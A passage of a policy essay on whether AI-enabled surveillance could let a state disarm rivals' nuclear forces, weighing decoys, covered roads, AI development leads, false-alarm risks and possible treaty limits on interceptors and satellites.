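Pimpale thinks the best protection for launchers is a tunnel of metal mesh over the road. The mesh would be fine enough to block radar, and opaque cloth on top would block cameras. Ukraine has put up mesh tunnels to protect against drones. The mesh would also block phone and GPS signals, so he expects a government to cover a few hundred miles of remote road on its own land instead of public highways.

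Decoys work well with covered roads, because the attacker cannot see which vehicle stops where. Suppose China built nine decoys for each of its 132 mobile launchers, at an invented price of $200,000 each. The 1,188 decoys would cost about $240 million. If the attacker could not tell the decoys from the launchers, it would need 1,188 more missiles, which would cost about $24 billion at $20 million each. If AI cut the price of a missile tenfold, the extra missiles would still cost about $2.4 billion, ten times as much as the decoys.

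Pimpale objects that convincing decoys also need staff. If each decoy needed a crew of ten at $30,000 a year per person, the crews would cost about $360 million a year, and after six years China would have spent as much as the attacker. So decoys are very cheap in a crisis or a short race, but less so if China has to maintain them permanently.

Navies also have cheap ways to counter the tracking of their submarines. They can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Soviet submarines used to pass close to friendly ships or sensors that could detect anything following them. This practice, which the Soviets called delousing, would also work against drones.

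The cheapest response may be to give commanders written orders in advance. British missile submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, so wiping out the British government would not prevent retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for the same purpose, although accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service.

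### Responses that get worse as hardware gets cheaper

China built at least 300 silos in about three years, so building silos is a realistic response for a state that notices the threat early. But silos lose more of their value than the other responses do when attacking becomes cheaper. If an attacker aims two single-warhead missiles at each silo, and each missile costs $20 million, it spends $40 million to destroy a silo that might cost about $21 million, the price of an American interceptor silo. Empty silos are then a good investment for the defender. If each missile costs $2 million, the attacker spends only $4 million per silo, far less than the defender spent to build it. Pimpale makes the same point about the cost-exchange ratio, and is probably right about silos.

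Loading more warheads onto existing missiles is better value, because the defender has already paid for the warheads. But Russia would need several years to add them to its land-based missiles.

Anti-satellite weapons would also lose much of their value. Lalwani suggests that a state in a crisis could destroy or blind satellites to open gaps in coverage, then move its launchers through them. An anti-satellite missile might cost $10 million, which is far less than a $100 million radar satellite but ten times as much as a $1 million one. The gap would also close within minutes, when the next satellite arrived. Jammers and ground-based lasers are more useful because the defender can use them repeatedly, but a jammer reveals its position. Any of these weapons could look like the start of a war, so a government would hesitate to use them until it was nearly sure an attack was coming.

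### Whether the leader adapts faster

Pimpale expects the attacker to respond to each countermeasure. If the defender covers its roads with mesh, satellites with lasers might detect exhaust gas seeping through. The defender could then seal and ventilate the covered roads, or run its launchers on electricity, at much greater cost. Better AI would let the attacker move through these rounds faster, and Pimpale thinks submarines and launchers could be exposed for periods between them.

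A simple model shows how long those periods might be. Suppose the attacker needs a months to defeat each countermeasure, and the defender then needs r months to introduce another. The defender is exposed for a share

r / (a + r)

of the time. If r is six months and a is 24, that share is 20 per cent. If AI cuts a to six months, it rises to 50 per cent. The attacker needs the submarines and the launchers to be exposed together, which would happen 4 per cent of the time in the slower case and 25 per cent in the faster one if the two were unrelated. An attacker could improve on this by bringing its new systems into service on the same day. A defender could improve on it by preparing the next countermeasure before it needed one.

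How long the attacker needs to respond depends on what it has to change. New software for recognising decoys might take days. A constellation of gas-detecting lasers would take years, because the attacker would have to test, build and launch the satellites. Covering a road takes much less time than building or replacing satellites, so Pimpale's reply is much stronger where the attacker can respond with software alone.

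He also argues that the defender could survive each round and still end up worse off. His example is the network of shelters that the United States once considered for its MX missile. In the best-known version, 200 missiles would have moved among 4,600 shelters, so an attacker would have had to hit all 4,600. With one attacking missile per shelter, that would cost $92 billion at $20 million a missile, but $9.2 billion at $2 million, which a superpower could easily pay. A defender that retreated from open roads to fixed shelters would have given up a response that stays cheap for one that becomes expensive.

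### A lead of seven months

The attacker adapts faster only while it has better AI. Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months and thinks it could easily reverse. In May 2026 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones.

If the United States starts building as soon as its AI is good enough, and its lead stays at seven months, China will have equally good AI seven months later, with 29 months of a three-year build still to go. If Chinese progress slowed to a fraction s of the American pace, China would need 7/s months to reach that level. China would go without such AI for the whole three-year build only if s were below about 0.19, or below about 0.12 for a five-year build.

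But American AI would keep improving too. A fixed lead in months becomes a bigger lead in ability when progress speeds up. With a seven-month lead, the leader's AI would be twice as good as its rival's if AI ability, on some suitable measure, doubled every seven months, and about 11 times as good if it doubled every two months. Pimpale expects something like this, because better AI would help its owner develop the next version. He also expects governments to guard AI research much more closely once they see it as a matter of national security.

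So far, however, ideas have leaked quickly. Pimpale notes that after OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek soon had similar models. Researchers change employers and take what they know with them. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of training their models on answers from its model, Claude. A spy could also steal a finished model. Tighter security would reduce the leaks, but it might also slow the leading state's progress. Anthropic says its own precautions already slow it down.

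Russia is the harder case because it has almost no AI industry. Pimpale assumes that Russian forces would rely on open models several years behind the best models. Epoch AI's four-month figure suggests a much smaller gap, at least while companies keep releasing strong open models and Russia can get enough chips to run them.

A military also has to put its AI to use. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), draws on interviews with senior national security figures, many of whom thought adoption would be decisive. One of them, former secretary of the Navy Richard Danzig, said that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. If the American armed forces took 24 months to adopt a new model and China's took 12, a seven-month American lead would become a five-month Chinese one.

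China could make up the lead just as easily by building factories faster. If it can build a plant 15 months faster than the United States, it would make up a seven-month lead twice over in one round of new factories. Pimpale recognises that a longer race favours China, which has more industry to make chips and power data centres. That industry would also help China defend itself, because it can dig silos and build launchers quickly. The United States would find this much harder, because it has no mobile launchers and its new Sentinel silos are still waiting for an environmental review. If China took the lead, the United States would depend mostly on its submarines and stored warheads.

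A defender might also sabotage the leader's AI projects, but Pimpale thinks cyber attacks would delay them by only several months. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that such attacks would be enough.

### Why deterrence may survive

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably hold. Much as in the race condition, they compare how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast the threatened states adapt. They think the defender has the advantage because it can create doubt with simple equipment, while the attacker has to be nearly certain about every submarine, launcher and silo at once and cannot rehearse the strike.

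They add that armed forces change slowly even when technology changes quickly. A new system needs testing, new doctrine and new chains of command, and a government has more reason to be careful when a mistake could start a nuclear war. They also point out that the United States never used its early monopoly on nuclear weapons to disarm the Soviet Union. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the Americans had only about 50 bombs as late as 1948 and could not have been confident of success.

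Some historical evidence supports the opposite view. Winter-Levy cites research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, who found that the Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter and change how it used them. This helped the US Navy track them. Historians often credit John Walker, an American who sold naval secrets to Moscow from the late 1960s, with showing the Soviets how exposed their submarines were. By the mid-1970s the Soviets had longer-range missiles that could reach the United States from waters near home, but they did not have really quiet attack submarines in service until the mid-1980s, more than a decade after Walker began spying.

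Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast, so that ten years bring a century of progress. Before its first patrol, the last of America's twelve planned Columbia submarines would then face sensors that would otherwise have arrived 50 years after the end of its intended life. This is only an illustration, and seawater would still limit what sensors could detect after a century of research. But a navy cannot redesign a submarine every few years, so it would have to rely on changes in tactics.

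Winter-Levy and Lalwani make an exception for very fast progress. They think other states might not adapt in time if AI went from below human ability to far above it within months. They want governments to take this possibility seriously even if it is unlikely.

Edward Geist, a scholar at the RAND Corporation, has a different reason to doubt that AI will expose nuclear forces. As Lalwani describes his argument, states could use AI to improve their deception as well as their surveillance, and these improvements might offset each other. Geist also argues that even an extremely advanced AI may be unable to compute solutions to some of the attacker's problems, though Winter-Levy is not sure he would accept this claim.

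AI could help China make decoys that look more like launchers, or launchers that look more like decoys. Suppose the attacker's software correctly recognises 95 per cent of China's 132 launchers and mistakes 5 per cent of the 1,188 decoys for real ones. The attacker would miss about seven launchers and waste missiles on about 59 decoys. Better decoys would make it waste more missiles, which it could afford if missiles were cheap. If China instead disguised its launchers so well that the software recognised only 80 per cent, the attacker would miss about 26. Cheap missiles would solve that problem only if the attacker fired at all 1,320 vehicles.

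Geist's argument works best when the two sides are fairly close in AI, because a state has to know roughly what a sensor measures in order to fool it. A rival far behind might spend years perfecting a decoy that looked right on radar, without realising that the attacker had begun to measure something else.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI and would use the time its deterrent gave it to strengthen its forces. The paper expects Russia and the smaller nuclear powers to lose out eventually, partly through economic decline. But economic decline does not disarm a state. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength and still cannot make it do much against its will.

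### Danger before any strike is possible

A government that thinks a rival could soon disarm it may build more warheads, put more of them on alert and plan to fire sooner, even if its deterrent still works. Pimpale expects the great powers to do all this because of that belief alone, and one reader of his article commented that the danger could therefore arrive well before the mid-2030s. Many analysts think fear of American missile defences and precision weapons is already one reason for China's new silos.

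Pimpale also says that the Soviet Union greatly expanded its stockpile in the 1980s because of American work on missile defence. The stockpile had already been growing for three decades, so it is hard to tell how much of the 1980s growth was a response to that work.

Researchers worry more about shorter decision times than about larger arsenals. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that states confident in their ability to retaliate will probably use AI cautiously in their nuclear forces. States that lack this confidence are more likely to adopt launch on warning, let local commanders decide when to fire, or automate parts of the decision.

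The article describes a false alarm in 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system had malfunctioned and told his superiors. An AI warning system would have to learn mostly from simulations, since there are no records of real nuclear attacks. If it made a similar mistake, an officer who had come to trust it might not question it, and a government in a hurry might already have removed the officer from the process.

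Suppose that a serious false alarm reaches a leader once every ten years, and that the chance of a mistaken launch is 1 per cent if the leader has 20 minutes to check it and 5 per cent if there are only five. Over 20 years, the shorter time would raise the risk of an accidental war from about 2 per cent to nearly 10. These percentages are invented, but there is little doubt that having less time to check would increase the risk. Rendall and colleagues also warn that fears of a first strike could make states quick to launch, even if the fears were unjustified.

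Pruet and colleagues explain that a weaker state has little reason to attack if it expects AI to strengthen its rival gradually, because it would lose more by fighting than by waiting. It may prefer to act first if it expects its rival to make a sudden and decisive gain. A state that believes it has time to respond is less likely to do anything drastic, so covered roads and decoys could calm a crisis as well as protect the launchers, if the state trusted them.

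### Limits on what both sides can see

A treaty could give both sides more time by limiting the parts of a first-strike arsenal that take longest to build. Pimpale suggests that the United States and China could in principle cap satellite constellations, interceptors, or the computing power they use for military research. Interceptors seem like the best choice because each side could count most of them from the ground.

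Nuclear powers have agreed to limit missile defenses before. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to have no more than 200 interceptors each, and two years later they cut the limit to 100. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

A cap on orbiting interceptors could be fairly generous. On the earlier estimates, a limit of 1,000 would give a state at most two or three shots at missiles fired together from the same place. That might stop a single North Korean missile but not a submarine's full load of missiles. If the state then broke the treaty and launched 20,000 interceptors a year, it would take about five years to reach 100,000, and its rival would know within the first few months.

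Radar satellites would be much harder to limit, because the same satellite can map floods, follow ships and track missile launchers, and nobody can tell from the ground what software it runs. Pimpale recommends developing ways to inspect suspicious satellites before launch. He also suggests using AI inspectors, which could examine secret equipment, report only whether it broke the rules, and then have their memories erased. The inspected state would have to be sure that the memories had been erased, and the other state would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the inspector.

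The bigger obstacle is that a state with a growing lead has little reason to accept a limit. Pimpale thinks the weaker side would have to offer large concessions, perhaps on trade or natural resources, and the leader would base its demands on the strength it expected to have later. The leader might then break the agreement once it was strong enough. He proposes that the leader make its promise believable by depositing something valuable, such as missile designs or an AI model, which the weaker state would receive if the leader cheated.

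Neither government can be sure that it will be the leader. While the gap is only seven months, each has some reason to accept a cap as insurance against falling behind. If the gap grows, the leader will lose that reason. Smaller agreements may be easier to reach in the meantime. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes another agreement, on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on the one that American and Soviet navies used during the Cold War to avoid collisions at sea. It would give the two sides a way to find out whether a drone following a submarine was the start of an attack, though it would not limit their arsenals.
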